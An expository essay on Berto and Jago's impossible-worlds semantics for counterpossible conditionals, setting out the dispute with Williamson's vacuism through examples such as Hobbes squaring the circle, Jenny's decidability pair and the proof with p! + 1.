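# Berto and Jago's impossible-worlds account of counterpossible conditionals

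## Hobbes and the squared circle: the dispute over counterpossibles

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something were true, such as "If it had not snowed last night, John's train would not have been late." Logicians write it A □→ B, where A is the antecedent (the "if" part) and B is the consequent. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago think that some counterpossibles are false, and they use impossible worlds, or ways things could not have been, to explain how. Timothy Williamson thinks that every counterpossible is true. The dispute matters outside the philosophy of language because people reason from impossible suppositions in mathematics, metaphysics and, lately, decision theory. In functional decision theory, an agent has to suppose that its own algorithm gives an output it does not in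 fact give.

Much of the discussion turns on a pair of sentences that Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, trace to the philosopher Daniel Nolan:

- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would not have cared.

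To square a circle is to construct a square of the same area using only a straightedge and compass. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought he had done this, but the construction is mathematically impossible. Still, most people judge it false that the children would have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle, and true that they would not have cared. The children had no way of knowing what Hobbes did in his study, and they had more urgent concerns.

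### Why the standard rule makes both sentences true

The standard account of counterfactuals, from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On the Stalnaker-Lewis rule, A □→ B is true if and only if B is true at all the closest possible worlds where A is true. The closest worlds are those most similar to the actual world in the respects that matter in the context. For John's train, we look at the worlds most like ours where no snow fell and check whether the train runs on time there.

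In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson takes the relevant sense of "possible" to be metaphysical possibility, the most inclusive kind that does not depend on what anybody knows. We know that thinking occurs, but the universe could have stayed lifeless forever. So "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" is an ordinary counterfactual, and it is false.

Applying the rule to Hobbes takes two steps:

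1. Squaring the circle is impossible, so Hobbes does it at no possible world. The set of closest worlds where he does it is empty.
2. The rule requires the children to care at *all* the worlds in that set. A claim about all the members of an empty set is true, since the set contains nothing that could be a counterexample. The same goes for the claim that they don't care.

So both sentences are true, and so is any other conditional that starts with Hobbes squaring the circle. Kocurek's survey of the debate, *Counterpossibles*, gives a more everyday example of step 2: if there are no zebras in my office, then all the zebras in my office are wearing pants. Lewis was willing to accept this. He wrote that one may shrug at an antecedent one can't seriously entertain and say, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

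Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is true. Non-vacuism is the view that some are true and some are false. People mostly associate vacuism with Lewis, but Kocurek finds Karl Popper defending it as early as 1959. Stalnaker, Angelika Kratzer, Jonathan Bennett and Williamson also hold it. The non-vacuists include Nolan, Linda Zagzebski, Edwin Mares, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, Boris Kment and Sara Bernstein. A few philosophers hold intermediate views. Barbara Vetter, for instance, thinks that counterpossibles are vacuous when we use them to talk about circumstances but not when we use them to talk about what the evidence supports. One could also hold that every counterpossible is false, but Kocurek found nobody who does.

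Most non-vacuists keep the Stalnaker-Lewis rule but drop its restriction to possible worlds. The closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle are then impossible ones, and in those worlds the children still do not care.

Berto and Jago developed their version of this over three works. Jago's *The Impossible* (2014) is about belief and content. As Lõbus (2018) explains in *Mark Jago, The Impossible*, people can believe impossible things, which makes no sense if believing something means standing in a relation to possible worlds where it is true. Jago therefore adds impossible worlds, and takes worlds of both kinds to be sets of sentences. Felappi, in *Content, the Possible and the Impossible*, compares impossible worlds to an Escher drawing, which exists although what it depicts could not. "Williamson on Counterpossibles", which Berto wrote with Rohan French, Graham Priest and David Ripley,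 was published online in 2017 and in print in 2018. It gives a formal semantics for counterpossibles and replies to Williamson's objections. Berto and Jago's book *Impossible Worlds* (2019) places that defence within a general theory of impossible worlds, in a twelfth chapter written with French, Priest and Ripley.

### What the two sides want from counterpossibles

The example of Hobbes and the children is slightly silly, but non-vacuists have more serious ones. Nolan (1997), in the paper *Impossible Worlds* (also the title of the later book), starts from disputes between experts. Nolan believes in proper classes, collections too big to be sets, and many others don't. If mathematical truths are necessary, one side holds a view that could not be right. Yet each side is good at working out what would be true if the other were right, and neither concludes that everything would be true. Berto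 and Jago make the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) with an example from Hartry Field: if the axiom of choice were false, the sizes of infinite sets would not all fall into a single order. This is a substantive mathematical claim, and it doesn't feel like an arbitrary choice among conditionals that are all equally true.

Williamson argues mostly from theory. He agrees that the sentence about the caring children sounds false, but attributes this to a rule of thumb that works well unless the antecedent is impossible. He also gives a couple of arguments that the simplest theory of counterfactuals leads to vacuism.

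One way starts from what the truth of a counterfactual could depend on. Suppose it depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those also make B true. If A is impossible, both sets are empty no matter what B is, so all counterpossibles have to share a truth value. But "if A were so, A would be so" had better be true. So they are all true. (This also disposes of the idea that they might all be false.)

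The other way is shorter. A strictly implies B when there is no possible world where A is true and B is false, which logicians write □(A ⊃ B). Williamson's principle is that strict implication brings the counterfactual with it:

□(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (A □→ B)

The principle that a strict implication entails the corresponding counterfactual looks hard to deny. If nothing could be red without being coloured, then surely if this had been red, it would have been coloured. But if A is impossible, there is no possible world where A is true, and hence none where A is true and B is false. So A strictly implies any B, and by the principle A □→ B is true, which is vacuism. The principle also helps Williamson define necessity and possibility in terms of counterfactuals. This is part of his explanation of how we know what is possible, which is that we use the same abilities we use for everyday "what if" questions.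 He therefore has a further reason not to give the principle up.

In support, he compares counterpossibles to "Every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false but is true on the standard logic of "every", because there are no golden mountains. Logicians took centuries to accept this, and he suspects the same is happening with counterpossibles.

Williamson is also right that some popular complaints about vacuism fail, and I think most non-vacuists should admit this. A vacuist has to accept "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5". Critics point out that Andrew Wiles could not have cited this sentence in place of his proof. That is so even if the sentence is true, because a proof can use only what has already been established, and the vacuist offers no way to establish this sentence without first establishing the theorem. Similarly, it would be odd to say in a discussion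 of English politics that if Hobbes had squared the circle he would have become Lord Chancellor. The vacuist can reply that this is true but misleading, since saying it suggests some political connection.

The positive case is less secure. Both arguments assume that only possible worlds bear on whether a counterfactual is true, which the non-vacuist denies. Williamson concedes that the theoretical pressures are "not obviously irresistible" for someone willing to accept impossible worlds. The non-vacuist can also keep the principle whenever A is possible, provided that a possible supposition never takes us to an impossible world. This covers nearly all the counterfactuals we use, including those about red things and late trains. Williamson can still appeal to the simplicity of one rule with no special cases. That gives his view some support, but how much depends on how good the apparent counterexamples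 are.

### Anna and the set containing only Anna

Take a woman called Anna, and the set whose only member is Anna, written {Anna}. On the usual view, the set exists at exactly the possible worlds where Anna does. But the dependence seems to run one way: the set exists because Anna does, and she owes nothing to the set. Now compare:

- If Anna had not existed, {Anna} would not have existed.
- If {Anna} had not existed, Anna would not have existed.

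The conditional that starts from Anna's absence sounds like an explanation, while the one that starts from the set's absence sounds backwards, as if Anna's existence depended on the set's. The Stalnaker-Lewis rule can't distinguish them, because the possible worlds without Anna are the same as those without {Anna}. To capture the difference, we would need worlds where Anna exists and {Anna} doesn't, and those are impossible. The pair suggests that counterfactuals are hyperintensional, meaning that they are sensitive to differences between sentences that are true at exactly the same possible worlds.

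Anna might never have been born, so both antecedents are possible and neither sentence is strictly a counterpossible. Worse, anyone who calls "If {Anna} hadn't existed, Anna wouldn't have existed" false has to give up even the restricted version of Williamson's principle, since {Anna}'s absence is possible and strictly implies Anna's. A non-vacuist who wants to keep the principle can suppose something impossible instead. If Anna had existed without {Anna}, the usual theory of sets would have been wrong, but it's not the case that if she had, she would have been a giraffe.

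How persuasive this is probably depends on how you understand the "because". Metaphysicians call the relation grounding, and Berto and colleagues cite Alastair Wilson's argument that non-vacuism follows if we understand grounding through counterfactuals. Someone who finds grounding obscure, or who thinks the backwards sentence is true because the set couldn't have been missing any other way, won't find this very persuasive.

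### Jenny's pair from computability theory

It would help to have a case where the verdicts come from somewhere other than intuition. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, found one. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finitely many steps. Three problems matter here:

- the validity problem: is a given sentence of the predicate calculus logically valid?
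- the halting problem: will a computer eventually stop when given a certain input?
- arithmetical truth: is a given sentence of arithmetic true?

None of them is decidable. But we can still ask which would become decidable if another were, and Jenny's pair gives two answers:

- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would also be decidable. (True.)
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would also be decidable. (False.)

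Mathematicians prove this with oracle machines. An oracle machine is a Turing machine (an idealised computer) with access to a device that correctly answers any question of a certain kind, such as whether a formula is valid. Some program can use the answers about validity to answer any question about halting, but no program can use them to answer any question about arithmetic.

The antecedent is impossible, not just beyond current technology. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no Turing machine decides the validity problem, and by the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, Turing machines can do whatever any algorithm can, so no algorithm decides it. Algorithms are abstract objects, which on the orthodox view exist necessarily or not at all, so no algorithm could have decided it either. Jenny allows that a deity might know all the answers, but the deity would not get them from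 an algorithm.

The obvious vacuist response is that this is loose talk for some theorem. That is harder to defend here than with Hobbes, because the textbooks use these conditionals to explain what the subject is. Martin Davis's 1958 book introduces it with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" For an unsolvable P, the vacuist's answer is "everything". Hartley Rogers's 1967 book, the main textbook for about two decades, explains reducibility between problems in similar terms. If we read reducibility that way and accept vacuism, every undecidable problem is reducible to every other, and the only distinction left is between decidable and undecidable problems.

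On the vacuist reading, particular theorems come out false when put in counterfactual terms. Gerald Sacks proved one such theorem in 1964 about computably enumerable problems, such as validity and halting, whose "yes" cases an algorithm could list one by one, given unlimited time. If one of these problems, A, is strictly below another, B, meaning that A is reducible to B but not the other way round, then some third problem of the same kind, C, lies strictly between them. But on the vacuist reading, A can be strictly below B only if A is decidable and B is not. C would then have to be both undecidable, to lie above A, and decidable, to lie below B, so no such C could exist.

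Jenny considers seven ways of explaining the conditionals away. They can't be disguised strict implications, because adding to the antecedent of a true strict implication never makes it false. "If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still not be" is true, but it becomes false if we add "and arithmetical truth were decidable" to the antecedent. Reading the conditionals as claims about fantastical hardware, such as a machine that does each step in half the time of the last and so finishes infinitely many steps in two minutes, also gives wrong answers, because such a machine could settle pairs of problems neither of which is reducible to the other.

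The vacuist's best option is to interpret the counterpossible in terms of an oracle. The true member of Jenny's pair then means that some algorithm would settle the halting problem if we gave it complete information about validity. Being given information is possible, so the counterpossible disappears, and Jenny accepts that the analysis gets every case right. He objects that the counterfactual has to be understood first. Rogers introduces reducibility through the counterfactual, then uses that intuitive notion to argue that a narrower technical definition leaves cases out and that the oracle definition does better, so Rogers's readers must already have understood the counterfactual. This is a good point about how a generation of mathematicians learned the concept, but I don't think it shows that vacuism "robs" the theory of its subject matter, as Jenny claims. Vacuism doesn't affect Sacks's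 theorem when the theorem is stated in terms of oracle machines. The vacuist still has the awkward task of explaining how anyone learns the difference between halting and arithmetic from sentences that are all trivially true.

McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, showed 86 biologists two counterfactual versions of a well-known biological model, with antecedents that many philosophers would class as metaphysically impossible. The biologists' judgments about whether an antecedent was possible were unrelated to their judgments about whether the counterfactual was true. So they don't seem to treat impossibility as a reason to call a counterfactual true. But Williamson would expect that from anyone relying on a rule of thumb, so the result is a weaker objection to his view than Jenny's theorems are.

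Jenny defends a cautious form of non-vacuism. His semantics lets the laws of computation vary from world to world but keeps classical logic at all of them, so a conditional whose antecedent is a contradiction is still vacuously true. Berto and his coauthors want some of these conditionals to be false too.

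## A contradictory supposition: how the semantics works

Classical logic holds at all of Jenny's worlds, so no contradiction is true at any of them. To make "if p and not-p were true, q would be true" false, we need a world where "p and not-p" is true and q isn't. The semantics of Berto, French, Priest and Ripley has such worlds because its impossible worlds can break any logical rule.

### Worlds, accessibility and truth

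A model in the semantics of Berto and colleagues has four parts:

- W is a set of worlds.
- N is the set of possible worlds, which is part of W. The rest of W are impossible worlds.
- R_A is an accessibility relation, and there is a separate one for each sentence A. If w R_A w′, then w′ is the same as w, other things being equal, except that A is true there.
- v is a valuation, which assigns truth values. At a possible world it assigns them only to atomic sentences, which have no logical structure. At an impossible world it assigns them directly to every sentence, however complex.

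At possible worlds, the usual rules determine whether complex sentences are true. For example, ¬A is true if and only if A is not, and □A ("necessarily A") is true if and only if A is true at every world in N. No such rules apply at impossible worlds. The valuation treats p ∧ q there like an atomic sentence, so p ∧ q can be true at a world where p is false. For any collection of sentences and any sentence outside it, there can be an impossible world where every sentence in the collection is true and the other sentence is not.

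The rule for counterfactuals, at a possible world w, is:

A □→ B is true at w if and only if B is true at every w′ such that w R_A w′.

This is the Stalnaker-Lewis rule, except that it uses the worlds R_A picks out instead of the closest possible worlds where A is true. An argument is valid if there is no *possible* world where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. So impossible worlds affect only counterfactuals, and the logic of "not", "and" and "necessarily" is standard.

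So far R_A could be any relation at all. Two constraints tie it to the idea of supposing A:

1. If w R_A w′, then A is true at w′.
2. If A is true at w, then w R_A w.

Constraint 1 guarantees A □→ A, since supposing A takes us only to worlds where A is true. Constraint 2 guarantees modus ponens, the inference from A and A □→ B to B. Let A and A □→ B both be true at a possible world w. Because A is true at w, w is one of the worlds that supposing A takes us to. Because A □→ B is true at w, B is true at all of those worlds, including w.

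Take a model with just two worlds, a possible world @ and an impossible world w. Let A be p ∧ ¬p, and let R_A relate @ only to w. Let the valuation make p ∧ ¬p true and q false at w. Then (p ∧ ¬p) □→ q is false at @, because R_A relates @ to w, where q is false. But (p ∧ ¬p) □→ (p ∧ ¬p) is true at @.

This shows that a conditional with a contradictory antecedent can be false while classical logic holds at every possible world, but not which such conditionals are false. We chose to make q false at w, and to get the right answer about Hobbes we would also have to choose R_A so that it leads to worlds where he squares the circle and the children don't care. Berto and his coauthors don't supply a full ordering of worlds by similarity that would determine these choices. They regard talk of similarity as problematic and optional, and they compare their system to K, the weakest standard modal logic,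 to which people add constraints as needed.

### Sets of sentences

The model works whatever impossible worlds are made of, but Berto and Jago take worlds to be constructed from sentences.

Graham Priest claimed that any of the usual accounts of possible worlds would also work for impossible ones. Jago (2013), in an article also called *Impossible Worlds*, argues that most of them won't. Lewis thought that possible worlds were concrete universes, as real as ours. If impossible worlds were like that, a real person somewhere would have squared the circle, and it's hard to see how that differs from someone having done the impossible. Jago rejects Lewis's, Kris McDaniel's and Takashi Yagisawa's versions of this kind of account. He also rejects Joseph Melia's and Theodore Sider's constructions, on which worlds are "ersatz", or stand-ins built out of other things.

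In *The Impossible*, Jago also builds ersatz worlds, but from a language whose words are parts of reality. As Felappi explains, the property of being adorable serves as its own predicate, and a bundle of properties that only Bertie has serves as Bertie's name. This is meant to ensure that a set of such sentences is about Bertie and not about words. But it requires some odd metaphysics. To represent a particle with spin 3, when nothing actually has spin 3, Jago needs a basic negative property of *not having spin 3*, which everything has. Lõbus objects instead that Jago explains what sentences mean by pairing them with more sentences, when a theory of meaning must at some point relate language to something outside it.

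These are reasonable worries about Jago's theory of content, but they matter less for counterpossibles. To apply the rule for A □→ B, we only need to know which sentences are true at each world, and a set of sentences is enough to settle that.

In a review of Berto and Jago's book, Hill (2020) argues that their whole account is misconceived. When Macbeth seems to see a dagger, the content of his experience is a way for things to be. Hill thinks this has to be a class of concrete worlds, because the visual system doesn't in general represent sentences, and so possible worlds are concrete. But impossible worlds would have to be made of sentences, and Hill thinks the two kinds of world should be alike, so there are no impossible worlds. The weak step is the premise that the two kinds should be alike, which Hill supports mainly by appeal to simplicity and which the formal model doesn't require.

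The other main problem Jago addresses in *The Impossible* is how far logic can fail. If Suzy knows that it's cold and rainy, it would be very strange to say that she doesn't know that it's cold. But if she knew everything that follows from what she knows by steps like this one, she would know every theorem of logic. So she must fail to make a trivial inference somewhere. Jago's answer is that it's always indeterminate where. The rules of inference are norms that a rational thinker has to respect, and ordinary thinkers break some of them, but we can never correctly say which trivial step Suzy missed.

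Counterpossibles raise a similar problem. If 5 + 7 were 13, some of arithmetic would be different, but presumably not all of it. Jago's answer doesn't directly apply here, because it concerns what thinkers fail to infer rather than what would have been true.

### Bjerring on worlds without structure

Intuitionistic logic rejects the law that "A or ¬A" is always true, but it treats "and" in the normal way. So this conditional should be true: if intuitionistic logic were correct and A ∧ B were true, then A and B would each be true. In *On Counterpossibles*, Bjerring uses this conditional to test impossible-worlds accounts.

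His first target is the view that impossible worlds are inconsistent but complete, containing either C or ¬C for every sentence C. He proves that each such world contains at least one of these breakdowns:

- C and ¬C are both true.
- C ∧ D is true, and so is the negation of C or of D.
- C and D are both true, and so is ¬(C ∧ D).

Intuitionistic logic forbids all of these breakdowns. If a single world is closest, it will contain some particular breakdown, so the account will wrongly make it true that this breakdown would have occurred if intuitionistic logic had been correct. If several worlds instead tie for closest, each with a different breakdown, then no one breakdown occurs in all of them. But then it's no longer true of any of these breakdowns that it would *not* have occurred, which is also wrong.

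Berto and his coauthors escape this argument because their valuation can make both C and ¬C false at an impossible world. But this leads to Bjerring's other objection, which I think is more serious. If any set of sentences counts as a world, there are plenty of worlds where intuitionistic logic is correct and A ∧ B is true but A isn't. Nothing about the worlds explains why the test conditional is true. We could stipulate that R_A excludes such worlds, but Bjerring says that we may then as well give the truth conditions directly, without worlds.

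He sketches an alternative that sorts worlds by logic. Each world contains everything that follows from its sentences in some logic or other, and if we suppose that a certain logic is correct, we consider worlds that obey it. This makes the test conditional automatically true.

One could add the same idea to the semantics of Berto and his coauthors as a constraint on R_A. Whenever A includes the claim that some logic is correct, R_A would lead only to worlds closed under that logic. The more anarchic worlds would still be available for stranger suppositions, such as that no logical rule holds at all. This seems like a good repair, but it partly concedes Bjerring's point, since the explanation would come from the constraint. It also doesn't help much with Hobbes, whose supposed feat has nothing to do with which logic is correct.

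### Hill on rules of thumb

Hill also doubts that we need impossible worlds to explain people's judgments. He assumes, with Berto and Jago, that Obama could not have had different parents, and considers this pair:

- If Obama had had different parents, he would have had different DNA.
- If Obama had had different parents, he would have been a coat hanger.

Hill suggests that we judge counterfactuals by looking for a causal or explanatory link. We know of such a link between parents and DNA, but not between parents and being a coat hanger. So the sentence about DNA seems true and the one about the coat hanger seems false, even if both are vacuously true.

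He proposes a different rule of thumb for mathematics: we accept a conditional when we can easily see how to deduce the consequent from the antecedent. "If there were finitely many primes, we could multiply them all together and add 1" passes easily. "If there were finitely many primes, Obama would have been a coat hanger" does not, unless you know Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A logician who knows the proof can see that the antecedent leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows, and may well call the sentence obviously true.

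Jenny's examples are a problem for Hill's rule. Computability theorists know that the validity problem is undecidable, and they could derive a contradiction from the supposition that it is decidable. By Hill's rule, they should conclude that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too. Instead they take that conditional to be false.

The suggestion about causal links is harder to dismiss. But everyone agrees that looking for such links works well for ordinary counterfactuals, so we need some independent reason to think it goes wrong exactly when the antecedent is impossible. Hill claims only that his proposals are "somewhat plausible conjectures". He also describes Berto and Jago as ranking worlds by similarity, which they decline to do in their chapter on counterpossibles, though his objection doesn't depend on this.

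### Which logical rules have to go

Williamson complains that non-vacuists may have to reject elementary principles of the logic of counterfactuals. He doesn't say which ones he has in mind, but it's easy to find candidates. Consider the rule that provably equivalent sentences can replace each other in the consequent:

1. (p ∧ ¬p) □→ (p ∧ ¬p) is true, because it has the form A □→ A.
2. In classical logic, p ∧ ¬p is provably equivalent to q ∧ ¬q, since neither can be true.
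3. So (p ∧ ¬p) □→ (q ∧ ¬q) is true.

The non-vacuist wants to be able to deny that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining.

A rule called Closure causes even more trouble. In the simplest case, it lets us infer A □→ C from A □→ B whenever B ⊃ C is provable. (The full rule allows several premises B₁, ..., Bₙ that jointly imply C.) A contradiction classically implies every sentence, so (p ∧ ¬p) ⊃ r is provable for any r. We start again from (p ∧ ¬p) □→ (p ∧ ¬p) and apply Closure to get (p ∧ ¬p) □→ r, so every conditional with a contradictory antecedent of this form is true, as vacuism claims.

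So something has to give: A □→ A, classical logic, or the two rules. Berto and colleagues give up the rules, and they regard this as a point in their favour, since the motivation for non-vacuism was that we can suppose something impossible without supposing all its consequences. (Swapping two names for the same thing can also fail inside a counterfactual, which is a separate complaint of Williamson's.)

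If A is impossible, we can't infer A □→ B from A □→ (B ∧ C), because an impossible world can make B ∧ C true and B false. The only conditional with antecedent A that the constraints guarantee is A □→ A. For any set of sentences that includes A, there is a model where exactly those sentences would be true if A were. So anyone who reasons step by step from an impossible supposition has to justify the steps by something other than this logic.

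### Keeping possible suppositions among possible worlds

For possible antecedents the situation is much better, provided that we add a third constraint, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition (SIC):

If at least one possible world makes A true, then R_A leads only to possible worlds.

Nolan discussed a version of SIC in terms of similarity, on which every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Bjerring accepts such a condition for logical impossibilities and quotes Nolan's remark that "the heavens will fall before (correct) logic fails us". Berto and colleagues admit that SIC is contentious as a claim about similarity. They find it more natural on their own reading of R_A, since we would expect that if A is possible, a world just like a possible world except that A is true is possible too.

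With SIC, both rules work again whenever the antecedent is possible. Suppose A is possible, A □→ B is true, and B ⊃ C is provable. B is true at all the worlds R_A picks out. By SIC, all these worlds are possible, so classical logic holds at them. C is therefore true at all of them, and A □→ C is true. If B and C are provably equivalent, the same reasoning works in both directions. It doesn't apply to the supposition that it is raining and not raining, because p ∧ ¬p is not possible. The rules also only let us replace the consequent. Replacing the antecedent with an equivalent sentence would need a further constraint, because each sentence has its own accessibility relation.

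SIC also has the consequence that a possible antecedent never counterfactually implies an impossibility. If A is possible and A □→ B is true, then the worlds we inspect are possible and B is true at them, so B is possible. (Strictly, we also have to assume that a possible supposition always leads to at least one world. The three constraints don't guarantee this, and if R_A led nowhere, A □→ B would be vacuously true for every B.)

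Two examples modelled on cases of Nolan's suggest that this consequence might be wrong. Suppose you trust the logician Kurt Gödel completely about mathematics. You might then say that if Gödel had announced that Fermat's Last Theorem was false, it would have been false. He could have announced this, so the antecedent is possible. But the theorem is a necessary truth, so the consequent is impossible, and by SIC the conditional is false.

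This verdict seems correct. If Gödel had denied the theorem, he would have been wrong. If you *learn* that he denied it, your trust in him is a good reason to doubt the theorem, but his denial wouldn't have changed the mathematics.

The other example is a bag of 63 balls. Suppose someone had shared out all the balls equally between two children without breaking any. This is possible, because there could have been 64 balls. But we weren't supposing anything about the number of balls, so it's tempting to hold it fixed at 63, and there is no possible world where the children get equal shares of 63 unbroken balls. A defender of SIC can reply that it depends on what we are supposing. If we suppose only that the children got equal shares, there would have been a different number of balls. If we suppose that they got equal shares *of 63 balls*, the supposition is impossible and SIC doesn't apply.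 This reply is reasonable, although it means that part of the antecedent can go unspoken.

Berto and his coauthors compare contradictory suppositions with ones that break laws of nature. When we ask what would have happened if John's train had left an hour earlier, we don't consider worlds where it travels faster than light. We consider such worlds only when the supposition requires them. Similarly, we should consider worlds where the laws of logic or mathematics fail only when a supposition forces us to.

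However, the comparison doesn't clearly favour SIC. Lewis thought that if the laws of nature are deterministic, even an ordinary supposition, such as a train leaving early, takes us to a world where a small miracle breaks one of our laws, since the alternative is changing the entire past. Someone could likewise prefer a small mathematical miracle to a large change in everything else. Some uses of functional decision theory seem to need this, because they reason from a possible action to an output that a fixed algorithm could not have given.

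## Hesperus, the largest prime and a wrong sum: Williamson's objections and the replies

Besides Closure, Berto and his coauthors give up a rule about names. If two names refer to the same thing, we can normally swap them without turning a truth into a falsehood. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, so a rocket that hits Hesperus hits Phosphorus. Williamson thinks we can make the same swap inside counterfactuals. He also argues that non-vacuists can't account for some ordinary mathematical proofs, and that their best examples only seem false because we judge them by a rule of thumb.

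### Two names for Venus

On the usual view of identity, Hesperus could not have been a different thing from Phosphorus, so these are both counterpossibles:

- If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus.
- If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus.

Berto and colleagues accept the conditional about Hesperus, which has the form A □→ A. They reject the one about Phosphorus, because nothing in the supposition suggests that Phosphorus would have been distinct from itself. (Page 277 of their 2019 chapter refers to sentence 12.22 where the argument requires 12.21.) They also point out that modern astronomy would be badly mistaken if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, whereas the mistake would be in modern logic if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star.

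Williamson replies with an argument that he considers "unproblematically valid":

1. If the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Hesperus.
2. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
3. So if the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Phosphorus.

Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, supports this by comparing two kinds of probability. If you don't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, you can be more confident that Hesperus will explode tonight than that Phosphorus will. But the physical chances have to be equal, because they are chances of the same event. In his view, swapping the names can make a difference only when we are talking about how people represent things, as we are with confidence and evidence. He thinks counterfactuals are normally about the things themselves, so swapping the names should make no difference to them,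 just as it makes none to physical chances.

Berto and his coauthors answer that counterfactuals can be hyperintensional without being about representation. They cite work on grounding, and there are similar examples about essence. Having Socrates as a member seems essential to the set {Socrates}, but belonging to the set doesn't seem essential to Socrates. This reply proves less than they need, because the examples show only that replacing a sentence with another that is true at the same possible worlds can change the truth value, not that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can. Williamson notes that an operator can block some replacements of the first kind while allowing all of the second. So a non-vacuist could still accept swapping names for the same thing, and Berto and his coauthors agree that non-vacuism doesn't strictly require them to reject it.

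Their better answer is that the rocket argument has an unstated premise, namely that the rocket could have continued on its course. Given this premise, SIC ensures that the closest worlds where it does so are all possible. Hesperus is Phosphorus at every possible world, so the rocket hits one if and only if it hits the other. The argument seems valid because nobody would think to doubt the premise.

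But this only covers names in the consequent. "If Hesperus were to explode tonight, so would the Moon" should also have the same truth value as "If Phosphorus were to explode tonight, so would the Moon." The semantics gives each antecedent its own accessibility relation, and none of the three constraints makes the two match. One could add a constraint requiring them to match whenever the antecedents are possible and differ only in names for the same thing.

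Williamson would still object that it is hard to believe "if" allows swaps in everyday use but stops allowing them when the antecedent is impossible, without speakers noticing. His main target here is Brogaard and Salerno, who rank impossible worlds partly by counting the sentences that conflict with background facts, which is nothing like how Lewis ranks possible worlds. Berto and his coauthors use a single rule for all counterfactuals, and whether swaps are allowed depends on which worlds the supposition leads to. This makes the change less mysterious, but they can keep the rule so simple because they leave R_A mostly unspecified.

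Williamson's example of furze and gorse, two words for the same shrub, is more difficult for non-vacuists. "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse" is trivially true. If the last word is changed to "furze", a non-vacuist will usually call the sentence false, though its structure and the meanings of its words are unchanged. Williamson concludes that if any set of sentences can be a world, counterfactuals work much like quotation marks. A non-vacuist could reply that the supposition is already a contradiction if the words are true synonyms, and require every world to treat synonyms alike. But then the Hesperus example works only if two names for one planet can differ in meaning, which philosophers have disputed for more than a century.

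The semantics also doesn't guarantee that Phosphorus would still have been Phosphorus, since anything can fail at an impossible world. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, try to fix this by distinguishing metaphysical from logical impossibility. If a supposition is metaphysically impossible but logically consistent, such as that water is not H₂O, their logic evaluates the conditional using only worlds that obey classical logic. Their logic has no names or identity sign, but if the usual laws of identity were added, we could suppose that Hesperus is not Phosphorus while keeping Phosphorus identical to itself.

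It gives us less than their example suggests, though. They want "If gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal" to be true, but in their system a metaphysically necessary truth can fail under a metaphysically impossible supposition. So something other than classical logic has to determine that gold stays a metal.

### The proof with p! + 1

Mathematicians often refute a claim by assuming it and deriving an absurdity, a method called reductio ad absurdum. Williamson's example is a variant of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. The proof goes:

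1. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime. Dividing p! + 1 by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime up to p divides it, and by supposition there are no other primes.
2. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite (a product of smaller numbers), because it is larger than p.
3. So if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite.

No number is both, so there is no largest prime. (In reality p! + 1 need not be prime. For example, 5! + 1 = 121 = 11 × 11. But its prime factors are always larger than p.)

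The last step works on any of these views, because if A □→ B is true and B is false, then A is false, by modus ponens. But non-vacuists have trouble showing that the three conditionals are true. If there were a largest prime, the numbers would be very different, so it is unclear why the facts about division used in step 1 would still hold. Williamson generalises the point to any hidden impossibility that leads by a long deduction to an obvious one. Non-vacuists use worlds where such deductions fail so that they can deny that the obvious impossibility would have followed, but a reductio asserts that it would have.

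One reply is that the "if" in a proof only signals that the mathematician is making an assumption and will drop it later, so it isn't a real counterfactual. Williamson answers that this implies that careful mathematicians mistake loose speech for strict speech. If non-vacuists can attribute such an error to experts, they can't object when he attributes one to everybody else.

Berto and his coauthors find it more illuminating to reply by appealing to context. Everyone agrees that context affects what we hold fixed. In Williamson's own example, whether Julius Caesar would have chosen catapults or nuclear weapons in the Korean War depends on whether we hold fixed his knowledge or the army's equipment. In Berto and his coauthors' semantics, context helps determine R_A. In a proof, we hold fixed the ordinary facts about addition and multiplication, and these make all three conditionals true.

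In other conversations we don't hold all of arithmetic fixed. Their example comes from finitism, a radical form of constructive mathematics on which there are only finitely many numbers. In a discussion of finitism, we could truly say that if the numbers came to an end, there would be a greatest prime. Here we can't hold fixed that every number has a successor. We also couldn't hold all of arithmetic fixed if we were asking what the physical world would be like with a largest prime.

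Williamson, who had seen their paper in typescript, replies that you can reject almost any valid argument by appealing to context. He also thinks that if we could set ordinary arithmetic aside, the context ought to shift at step 3, where "both prime and composite" makes the conflict between arithmetic and the supposition obvious. But the argument remains compelling there. He adds that even if context changes how we rank worlds, it doesn't follow that it changes which worlds we rank.

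The point about ranking doesn't affect this semantics, which includes all the impossible worlds from the start. A natural answer to the point about shifting is that someone proving that there is no largest prime *wants* the supposition to fail, so there is no reason to rescue it. This fits the distinction *Against Vacuism* draws between reasoning from a statement to find out whether it is true and supposing it, true or not, to see what would follow. The paper's objection to Williamson is that he considers only the first.

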